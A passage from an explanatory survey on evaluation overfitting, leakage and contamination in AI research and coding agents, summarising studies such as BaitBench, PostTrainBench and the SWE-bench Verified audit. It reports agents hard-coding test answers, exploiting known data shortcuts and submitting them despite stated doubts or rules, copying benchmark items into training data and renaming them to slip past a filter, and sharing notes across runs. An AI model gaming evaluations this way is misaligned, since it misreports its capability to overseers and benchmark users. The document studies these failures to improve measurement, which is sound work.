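Most of this gap is probably not adaptive overfitting in the statistical sense. Only one of the 11 had the answers to its two examples written into the code. The held-out cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so they are not fresh draws from the same source. The builders also left many of the agents unfinished, so they worked on the two examples but broke on held-out cases. Across all the from-scratch tasks, 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

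Another five tasks, in which the builder improves a working agent, give cleaner evidence. The researchers draw the example and held-out cases from one pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the examples and only 1.8 on the held-out cases. There were about 22 example cases per task, so 13 points is roughly three more cases solved. The evaluation keeps whichever version scored highest on the examples, so luck in selection must account for part of the difference.

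But Wang and colleagues found code or instructions fitted to particular visible cases in 14 of these 25 runs. On one benchmark, PinchBench, two builders made agents that used keywords to identify a task's category and then followed a prepared procedure for that category. These agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases but lost about 15 points each on the held-out cases.

### Twelve runs on recitation transcripts

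The clearest record of agents writing special cases comes from a real app that checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked agents to write a program that takes an error-filled speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text between them. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

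In the first study, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they could inspect, with no held-out set, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers for each mistake.

All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex was only modestly ahead at that stage, but it continued for up to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, largely by adding special cases. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program also mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its answer. Both agents had the same instructions, which did not forbid any of this.

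For the second study, the researchers divided the recordings into 151 for the search and 107 for a held-out test. Codex's programs no longer contained hard-coded verse numbers. Askarbekuly and colleagues at one point credit this to "one paragraph of disclosure", which told the agents about the held-out test. Their design can't show that, as they acknowledge elsewhere. They had also introduced the split itself, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another, and any of these changes might have been enough to prevent the hard-coding.

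The generalisation gap remained after memorisation ended. Two of the three Codex runs scored about 0.008 on the search recordings and about 0.08 on the held-out ones. The third scored 0.59 on the held-out test because it mistook one recording of another kind for a recitation, and the test had only two recordings of that kind. Excluding the part of the score affected by this mistake, Codex averaged 0.085 on the held-out test and Claude Code 0.121. Codex therefore had the better program despite its larger gap, and its last rounds of tuning brought no benefit but did no harm.

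The best program scored 0.079, against 0.760 for the hand-built software it later replaced. The 0.079 slightly overstates the program's performance, because the researchers chose which program to deploy using the held-out scores.

Information also leaked between runs. One Codex run worked in a folder that shared its version history with other runs, and it read the logs of the first study and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Nobody had forbidden either behaviour. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs of the second study and repeated them, giving each new run a fresh copy of the project with no shared history and no test file. They can't rule out similar leaks in the first study, where all six runs shared one history. Apart from any effect on the scores, such leaks mean that an agent's three runs may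 not be independent evidence.

### When the measurement is at fault

Earlier work on research agents found that their test performance rises for some hours and then declines as the search continues. Researchers attributed the decline to overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that it came from how performance was measured. In those systems, each agent chose its own validation split, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own score. One candidate could look better than another because its validation items were easier or because its scoring code had a bug, as with the perfect log-loss that came from comparing words with numbers.

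Private splits, where each program draws its own validation items, also remove a natural protection against selecting a program that was merely lucky. When similar programs are scored on the same items, chance shifts their scores in mostly the same way, so it has less effect on which one ranks highest.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced self-reported scores with what they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, they divide the labelled data once, and every candidate faces the same division:

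- 80% is training data, which the agents can see.
- 10% is a search set. A separate program scores each candidate on it, and the agents see the score but never the labels.
- 10% is a selection set, which nobody uses until the search is over. It then decides which candidate to submit.

They tested this on 30 past Kaggle competitions, measuring where each submission would have ranked among the human entrants. Performance stagnated between 24 and 72 hours with self-reported scores but kept rising with the new protocol, whose advantage grew from 13.0 percentile points at 24 hours to 18.4 at 72.

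If the agents had been overfitting the search set, choosing the final candidate by its search score should have given worse test results than choosing it by its score on the untouched selection set. The difference was marginal, and test performance continued to improve either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation caused the earlier decline, though they warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power. Their comparison doesn't show which part of the protocol mattered most, because they introduced fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring together.

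A later paper, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), also found a gap between the candidates that agents chose by validation score and the ones that did best on the test. This gap was a particular problem for search strategies that share little information between rounds. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the gap may grow with the number of different validation methods in use rather than the number of submissions.

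### What separates the two regimes

The best-supported condition for overfitting is access to the validation items themselves. Every exploit in the stress test by Bertran and colleagues required the validation data during training. When the same kind of agent saw only scores, the gaps were small on all eight datasets, even after hundreds of rounds. The printed answers in the recitation study gave Codex similar access.

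Access to validation data does more damage when the agent can write special cases. A program made of hand-written rules can gain a new rule after every failure, which is how both the recitation programs and the PinchBench agents grew. A training recipe offers no obvious way to store the answer to a particular item. This fits the suggestion by Recht and colleagues that standard training methods protect a benchmark by limiting what people can submit to it.

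The size of the validation set matters even when the agent has no access to it, since the selection bias in Hu and Tang's loops was far larger with 16 items than with 256. Very small sets also give the agent too little information about the task. Wang and colleagues varied the number of example cases on two tasks, with three runs for each setting. Going from no examples to two raised the held-out score by about 30 points on both tasks. Adding two more made no improvement on one task and lowered the score on the other from 33.5 to 15.2, though three runs are too few to conclude much from this.

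The evidence is weakest on the effect of pressure in the instructions. Bertran and colleagues always combined aggressive instructions with open access to the data, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Pressure isn't necessary for an agent to memorise answers, because Codex did so under neutral instructions, although Claude Code did not under the same instructions. Whether pressure alone is sufficient is unknown. None of these studies tested this by telling an agent to maximise its score at all costs while showing it only scores on several thousand hidden items.

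## How can a dataset itself give away the test answers?

Training data may already contain information about the test answers, which can give an agent a false gain even if it never opens the validation files or runs hundreds of rounds. Human researchers made this mistake long before agents did. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews of published research from 17 scientific fields. All 22 had found leakage, in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, covering 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

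These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where someone looked for it. Most of the reviewers read papers without checking the code, so they probably missed some errors. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the true total is far higher, since systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers sampled. One review of attempts to predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

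Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. Two of them, preprocessing on all the data and choosing features on all the data, work in much the same way.

### Test data that are not separate

The most basic error is to have no test set and report the score on the training data. All 15 papers in a 2001 review of research on family relations did this. In *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) show how misleading such a score can be. They tried to predict early births from gene activity in the mothers' blood. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model that did best on the training data scored 0.99 on that data and 0.54 on test patients. When they scrambled the labels so that there was nothing to learn,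 a neural network still scored 0.80 on the training data.

Other researchers split their data only after processing all of it together. In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported 99% accuracy in predicting heart disease from a US health survey. Only about 8% of the respondents had heart disease, so the original researchers balanced the data by adding artificial cases made from real ones. They then split the enlarged dataset at random, which left near-copies of some test cases in the training data. The original researchers' best program classified each case by its two nearest neighbours, a method that benefits especially from near-copies. Eltawil and colleagues got 92% accuracy when they repeated this procedure and 77% when they split the data first. Leakage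 may not explain the whole difference, because balancing first also changes the mix of sick and healthy people in the test set.

Choosing features on all the data can do even more damage. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used 22,277 measurements of gene activity from each of 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. If none of the measurements were related to the disease, about 1,100 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Someone who picks the best measurements using all 59 people therefore picks flukes that also hold for the test patients. Models built this way had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.711 when the selection used only training patients. Filtering the measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUROC even when it used all 59 people.

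Duplicates cause trouble even if everyone splits the data into training and test sets first. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) studied a benchmark for predicting how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. They found that 49% of the test cases had close matches in the usual training data. To show how much such matches could help, they predicted each test case's binding strength by averaging those of the five most similar training cases. The predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true values, comparable to that of some published deep-learning models.

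Graber and colleagues then removed the close matches and retrained two published models. One model's performance fell almost to that of the lookup program, while the other's fell much less. Finding close matches therefore doesn't by itself show that a particular result depended on them.

### Information that will be missing in use

A model may rely on a feature that won't be available when the prediction is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, a 2024 paper on AI in law, describes many studies that predict a verdict from the text of the final judgment, which already contains the verdict.

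Subtler hints can remain after researchers remove the verdict. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted the outcomes of claims at the UK Employment Tribunal from summaries of its judgments. Their best model used three-word phrases and scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. They then used a language model to identify phrases that hinted at the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it marked 200 of the 5,000 phrases. A model given only those 200 scored 56.1.

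Retraining without the 200 phrases still gave 61.6, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the summaries also contain legitimate information. That may be too optimistic, because a law professor who checked 30 of the phrases agreed with the language model's sorting on only 53% of them. The remaining 4,800 may well include hints that the model missed.

When a dataset has several records from each person, customer or machine, a random split puts records from the same source in both the training and test sets. A medical model can then recognise the person instead of the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared random splits with splits that keep all of a person's records in one set. For detecting Parkinson's from 195 voice recordings of 32 people, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when each person was kept in one set. In a second dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients,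 the model predicted how severe their symptoms were. The share of variation it explained fell from 0.105 to −0.037, so for new patients it did slightly worse than predicting the average severity every time.

Whether it is leakage to test a model on people who also appear in its training data depends on the claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example using data that resemble brain recordings from 30 people, where randomly splitting short segments produces 97% accuracy. That figure measures accuracy on new segments from people in the training data, but is little evidence of accuracy on new people. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when the claim is about cases related to the training data in the same way as the test cases. A clinic that only wanted to follow the same 42 Parkinson's patients could reasonably train a model on their earlier recordings.

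Time order matters whenever a model is meant to forecast. Suppose a dataset contains two years of support tickets, and in March of the second year a new product failed and every ticket about it was urgent. If someone splits the data at random, some of the March tickets land in the training data, and the classifier learns to label tickets that name the product as urgent. It then gets the other March tickets right, including those from the first hour of the failure, when a classifier in real use would have had no such examples. Princeton University's list includes a review of software engineering research that found errors of this kind in 11 of 58 papers.

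A test set can also differ from the population the claim is about. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated its accuracy. Models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital did not generalise to another hospital's images. No test answer reaches the model in either example, so neither is leakage in the strict sense. Kapoor and Narayanan include such cases because they also inflate the estimate of performance.

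Leakage can reverse a scientific conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war whose data and code were public. Four had leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine learning models beat older statistical ones. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three papers and cut it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers alone.

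### BaitBench

Research agents often receive datasets that nobody has checked for such faults. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured whether agents tamper with the evaluator or read held-out data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the shortcut is in the data they are asked to model.

Prasad and colleagues first tried to provoke cheating in Karpathy's loop by telling agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results and by setting unreachable targets. None of these runs showed clear cheating, which is some evidence that pressure alone is not enough to cause cheating, but there were only a few runs. They then built three artificial tasks in which they knew exactly what the shortcut was.

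Each row of data has 50 numerical features and a target to predict. The agent gets training data and a public test set, on which it can check its score any number of times. The researchers also score its final program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

In the entity-overlap task, each row belongs to an entity, which could be a customer or a device. The row also carries the entity's name. For a row with features x from entity e, the target is

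y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

The term βᵀx is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every entity, so an agent can learn them from the training data and apply them to any entity. The offset b_e is a random number drawn once for each entity, and the features contain no information about it. Every entity on the public test also has four rows in the training data, so an agent can predict the average of those four targets, which already includes the offset. The hidden test has only new entities, so there are no earlier targets to average.

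The weighted sum accounts for about 40% of the variation in the target, the offset for another 40%, and noise for 20%. A model that learns the weighted sum perfectly, but not the offset, therefore leaves 60% unexplained on both tests, a typical error of 0.77 standard deviations of the target. Averaging the four training targets leaves only about 25% unexplained on the public test, a typical error of 0.50. On the hidden test, a program that relies on these averages can do no better than guess the overall mean, and its error rises to about 1.0.

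The near-duplicate task has no names. Its rows come in groups of five, four in the training data and one on the public test. If u is the feature vector behind a group, every row in it has the same target:

y = β′ᵀu + ζ

Here ζ is a random offset drawn once for the group, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The researchers blur the features of each row very slightly but copy the target exactly. An agent that finds the nearest training row and copies its target makes no error on the public test, while a perfect model that doesn't copy targets has an error of 0.8. The hidden test consists of new groups with no copies in the training data. Each has its own ζ, which nobody can work out from the features.

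In the no-signal task, as in the first experiment by Dwork and colleagues, the features are random noise and each label is a coin flip. The right response is therefore to report that there is nothing to learn. An agent can still raise its public score through selection bias or by reading the public labels, which are in a file it can open. The instructions for all three tasks forbid using those labels except through the evaluator.

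### What the agents did

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent had 180 runs, ten for every combination of three tasks, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions. One set contained only a request for the best score, and the other added a rule that gains from leakage, duplication or entity overlap did not count. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each final program exploited a shortcut.

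Averaged over the two judges, 57.1% of runs did. The rate was 82.5% on entity overlap, 72.5% on near-duplicates and 16.3% on the no-signal task. The no-signal figure understates how often agents broke the rules. Many read the forbidden public labels and used them to compare models, but the judges were told not to count this unless it affected the final program.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that recorded some, its rate was 46.8%. Newer models have superseded all seven agents, so these rates don't show how often current models take such shortcuts.

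The added rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Prasad and colleagues also asked four of the agents to label each experiment valid or invalid as they logged it. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with labelling and 55.6% without it.

Shortcuts were more common with less data, at 70.7% for 100 rows and 47.9% for 100,000. This may be partly because small datasets made it hard to do well without a shortcut. With 100 rows, the entity-overlap task has only 20 entities, far too few to estimate 50 feature weights well.

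The table shows how much worse the final programs did on the hidden test than on the public one. This gap is the difference in accuracy for the no-signal task and in prediction error for the other two. Each judge's verdict counts separately, so most runs appear twice.

| Task | Verdict | Number of verdicts | Median gap | Worse on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Shortcut | 135 | 25 points | 96.3% |
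| No signal | No shortcut | 689 | 0.5 points | 69.4% |
| Entity overlap and near-duplicates | Shortcut | 1,076 | 1.005 | 100% |
| Entity overlap and near-duplicates | No shortcut | 340 | 0.012 | 72.4% |

These gaps don't confirm that the judges were right, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. They were also instructed to flag a program that showed the expected gap. Prasad and colleagues therefore call the comparison a coherence check, not an independent validation. A third language model, from a different model family than the agents, flagged 59.5% of the runs, but it used the same instructions. Each judge agreed with human annotators on 19 of 25 deliberately difficult cases.

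The gap between a program's error on the public test and its error on new entities doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If the error is much larger on new entities, the program has not achieved what its public score suggests.

### Cheating or a mistake?

Prasad and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, and sometimes cheating, though the agent may not have known it was doing anything wrong. The judges' definition also covers "ordinary optimization" that happens to produce a program which fails on the hidden test.

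An analyst could easily do this by accident in the near-duplicate task. Two rows from the same group are typically about 0.15 apart in feature space, while two unrelated rows are about 10 apart, so a standard nearest-neighbour method would find the copies every time, even if the analyst didn't know they existed. Someone who tried five standard methods and kept the one with the best public score would probably submit the nearest-neighbour method.

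Using the entity's name is more deliberate, but it isn't always wrong. If the entities were a power company's existing customers and the task was to predict their electricity use next month, averaging each customer's past use would be sensible. The basic instructions set the lowest error as the goal and left out that the program would have to work on new entities. Their sample log even had an entry for trying the "target mean by group", which is essentially the entity shortcut, though the entry was marked as discarded. The runs with the added rule are better evidence of misconduct, because that rule explicitly ruled out entity overlap and duplication.

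The agents' own comments are also evidence. Both judges flagged 681 runs, and another language model read the agents' comments in them. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 16.6%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the program anyway. Prasad and colleagues also report that 92.4% of the runs showed some awareness, but that figure includes general remarks about overfitting, which don't show that the agent had noticed the shortcut.

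Human researchers have made comparable errors without noticing. Hornaday and colleagues suspect that an earlier study of preterm birth chose its genes using all the patients, and they admit doing the same in their own first attempt. A reviewer of a rejected manuscript pointed out the error. Their neural network's test AUROC was 0.85 with the error and 0.54 without it. Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

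An auditor can reject a claimed improvement without deciding whether the agent meant to cheat. Scoring the program on new entities is enough to show that the gain doesn't carry over to them. To accuse the agent of cheating, the auditor needs other evidence, such as what the instructions allowed and what the agent wrote while it worked. That evidence can change even when the result doesn't. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs in which the same agent took the shortcut both with and without the added rule. Agents openly questioned the method in 26.5% of runs with the rule, compared with 9.7% without it, but they still submitted it.

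## How do test answers reach an agent from outside the dataset?

An agent may have the test answers even if the dataset is split correctly and has no duplicates or shortcuts, because copies of most well-known tests exist elsewhere. The training data for the agent's language model may have included the test. The agent may also find the test on the web while it works, or put test items into training data that it builds for another model. All three are forms of contamination, and none requires access to the held-out files.

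### Answers the model remembers

For about a year and a half, AI companies used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to measure how well their models write software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, with 500 problems selected from an older benchmark after engineers had screened out faulty ones. Each problem is an issue that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the developers fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code passes tests it can't see.

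In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and memorisation as the reasons.

To check the tests, software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives that function another name. The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the best score at the time was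 80.9%, so a model that didn't know the unstated details had little room to improve on that score.

Faulty tests also make memory more useful when they require details missing from the task description, because a model can pass only by guessing those details or already knowing them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

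OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

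All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. The published example for Gemini is more convincing than the one for Claude. Gemini received only a problem's identifier and returned the fix with the correct line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix before. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment came from code that the fix deleted. Claude could have learned it from the project's public files without seeing the benchmark, and any model attempting the problem is given that code anyway.

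The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems and fixes. But OpenAI does not report how many problems each model remembered or how many points memory added, so it is unclear how much of the latest improvement, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, came from memory.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Leading models had passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. To pass the others, a model has to guess well or remember the answer, and we can't tell from the score which it did.

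In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be especially useful here, because if a model does much worse on the cleaner subset, part of its main score probably comes from memorisation or faulty tests.

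### Answers the agent looks up

An agent with web access can find a test that its model has never seen. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns clues to an answer that come from the test itself.

One study ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks and checked whether they had retrieved copies of the questions from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rates on the other two benchmarks were about 1% and 2–4%. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that instead.

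On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the affected questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this changes the score on the whole exam by at most about half a point.

The true effect could be larger, because this count covers only one website. Scores on two of the benchmarks also fell when the agents could search only pages older than the benchmark, though some of the excluded pages may have been legitimate sources. The effect also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

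Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks in their study of contamination, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested six medical benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches outsiders can inspect. They recorded separately whether a search returned web addresses associated with a benchmark, whether a retrieved page contained the question or its source passage, and whether a page contained the question and its answer.

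These distinctions greatly affect the count. On the MedXpertQA benchmark, suspicious addresses turned up for 994 of 2,450 questions, but the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 23. Matching addresses alone would have given a contamination rate of 41% instead of 1%. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the agent retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated performance by up to 4%. This figure is less reliable than Scale AI's because Wang and colleagues used only 149 questions, compared different groups of them, and assumed the groups were equally hard. The agent retrieved explicit answers to three of the questions, which could add at most two percentage points, so the rest of the 4% may well reflect chance or easier questions.

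Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, measured the effect of blocking leaks on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that normally require long, persistent web searches. They counted a run as leaked if a program detected a search or page request aimed at benchmark material and a judge model confirmed that the returned content closely matched the question. Their safeguards block dataset pages on Hugging Face, code repositories on GitHub and any address containing a benchmark's name. They also filter search queries and results, and restrict the agent's access to local files.

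| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, no safeguards | Accuracy on those runs, safeguards | Overall accuracy, no safeguards | Overall accuracy, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
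| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Agents-A1 was less than a point behind Apodex-mini without safeguards and almost six points behind with them, so leakage had hidden most of the difference between the two. Agents-A1 still solved 46.5% of the affected questions under the safeguards, about half as many as before, so an agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. The drop may also slightly overstate the effect of leakage, because a filter that blocks GitHub repositories can remove legitimate sources too.

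Blocking websites doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. When Pang and colleagues removed all search tools and local files, GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions, while a group of smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. This isn't proof that GPT-5.5 had seen the benchmark, since it may just know many facts. But a model that already suspects the answer can use the web just to confirm it, which is much easier than the task BrowseComp was designed to measure. Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some BrowseComp answers in unintended ways, and the company corrected the model's published scores.

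### Test items in the training data an agent builds

A research agent often has to collect or write training data for another model, and test items can end up in that data. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, but no training data or starter code. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 pairs, and the leading agents attempted each pair three times.

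The rules forbade training on test data, submitting a different model or changing the evaluator. Another language model examined the code and data from each run. If it found contamination or a substituted model, the run received the raw model's score instead of its own.

This penalty removes the reward for cheating, but it makes average scores harder to interpret. Suppose an agent scores 80% on a benchmark in two runs, and the judge flags its third run, which is given the raw model's score of 1.5%. The agent's average is 54%, the same as for an agent that scored 54% every time without cheating.

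One of the seven benchmarks, BFCL, tests whether a model can call software functions with the right arguments. Its public copy on Hugging Face has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation items, so an agent that trusts the name will train on the test. In GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 12 runs on BFCL, Rank and colleagues found this violation with three of the four raw models. It may well have been an honest mistake, since the OpenAI agents wrote in their notes that they should avoid test contamination.

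The same agent also produced one of the paper's most impressive results on the same benchmark. It trained Google's raw Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, while Google's post-trained version scores 67%. The judge presumably cleared that run, because a flagged run would have received the raw model's score. But Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss violations, and a mislabelled test set was readily available, so somebody should check this result manually.

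Other violations are harder to excuse. In a later group of agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. It copied test questions into its scripts as if they were examples it had made up. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a health benchmark and wrote training data to match them.

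Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such opportunities, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. This is weak evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Newer models have also replaced all of these agents.

In one of the flagged strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Researchers routinely do this with validation data, but here the final score came from the same benchmark. Agents could run the benchmark's scoring script during their ten hours, so it served as a validation set even in runs without contamination, and selection bias could have inflated those scores too.

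### Why text matching misses copies

The usual defence is to compare texts. A typical filter cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and removes any training document that contains one of them. This catches exact copies but can miss reworded ones. For example, a test question might be "A shop sells three pencils for 40 cents. How much do 12 pencils cost?" and a training document might contain "At 40 cents for every three, what would a dozen pencils come to?" The solution and answer are the same, but the questions share no run longer than two words. Matching two-word runs would catch the reworded question, but it would also delete most of the harmless training data.

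Program code has the same problem. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own filter to keep HumanEval problems out of its training data. The filter searched for function names from the benchmark, each followed directly by an opening bracket. Adding `_custom` to the end of a name separates it from the bracket, so the filter misses it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 added this suffix to copied problems and left the logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged.

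Datasets made from other datasets are even harder to catch. Claude Opus 4.6 also trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public collection that contains problems derived from HumanEval. The collection's name doesn't include "HumanEval", so a list of forbidden datasets would miss it unless somebody had traced the problems to their source. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords, and that AI companies filter out documents containing canary strings, unique markers placed in benchmark files. But someone who rewrites the questions and publishes them elsewhere may not copy the marker.

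A language model that compares meaning can catch more leaks. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on one medical benchmark. It detected 83% of the answer leaks with no false alarms, but the setting was fairly easy because the judge was given both the question and the retrieved page. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison to find out what a commercial model has memorised, because AI companies disclose only part of their training data.

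### A working method may not be a discovery

Fresh test items can expose a score inflated by remembered answers, but they will not reveal that an agent remembered a method. Suppose an agent raises the ticket classifier's accuracy from 70% to 78% by replacing its word counts with a standard pretrained language model, and 1,000 fresh tickets confirm the gain. The company should use the new classifier, but the result is no evidence that the agent can discover methods, because thousands of public tutorials describe this method.

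"It works" and "the agent found it" therefore need separate checks. A clean held-out test can support the first claim. For the second, someone has to find out what was already known and what the agent had access to:

- A search of published papers and code may turn up the same method. It can also miss it, since people describe one idea in many different ways.
- If a method first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model can't have remembered it, though the agent may have retrieved it during the run.
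- The run's logs show which pages the agent opened and whether it read another agent's work, as one did in the recitation study. They don't show what the model remembered, unless it happens to mention it, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

An auditor can also test whether a model proposes the same method without doing any of the research.

The second claim matters to readers who want to predict how soon AI will make research breakthroughs, because applying known methods well is a different ability from finding new ones. Readers who only need a better classifier can ignore it.

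PostTrainBench mostly measures the first of those abilities. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard technique of training a model on example answers, and put most of its effort into data and settings. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30% by only teaching a raw model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. Such an improvement can be real and free of contamination without involving any new idea.

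## How different from the search data must a held-out test be?

A held-out test can be too similar to the search data even if its items are new and their answers never leaked. If a shortcut works throughout a dataset, it also works on the held-out part, and a candidate method that relies on it will pass. The tester therefore has to choose how the test should differ from the search data, for example in its customers, hospitals or problem sizes. But a test that differs too much will fail methods that do everything their makers claimed.

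### What a random split misses

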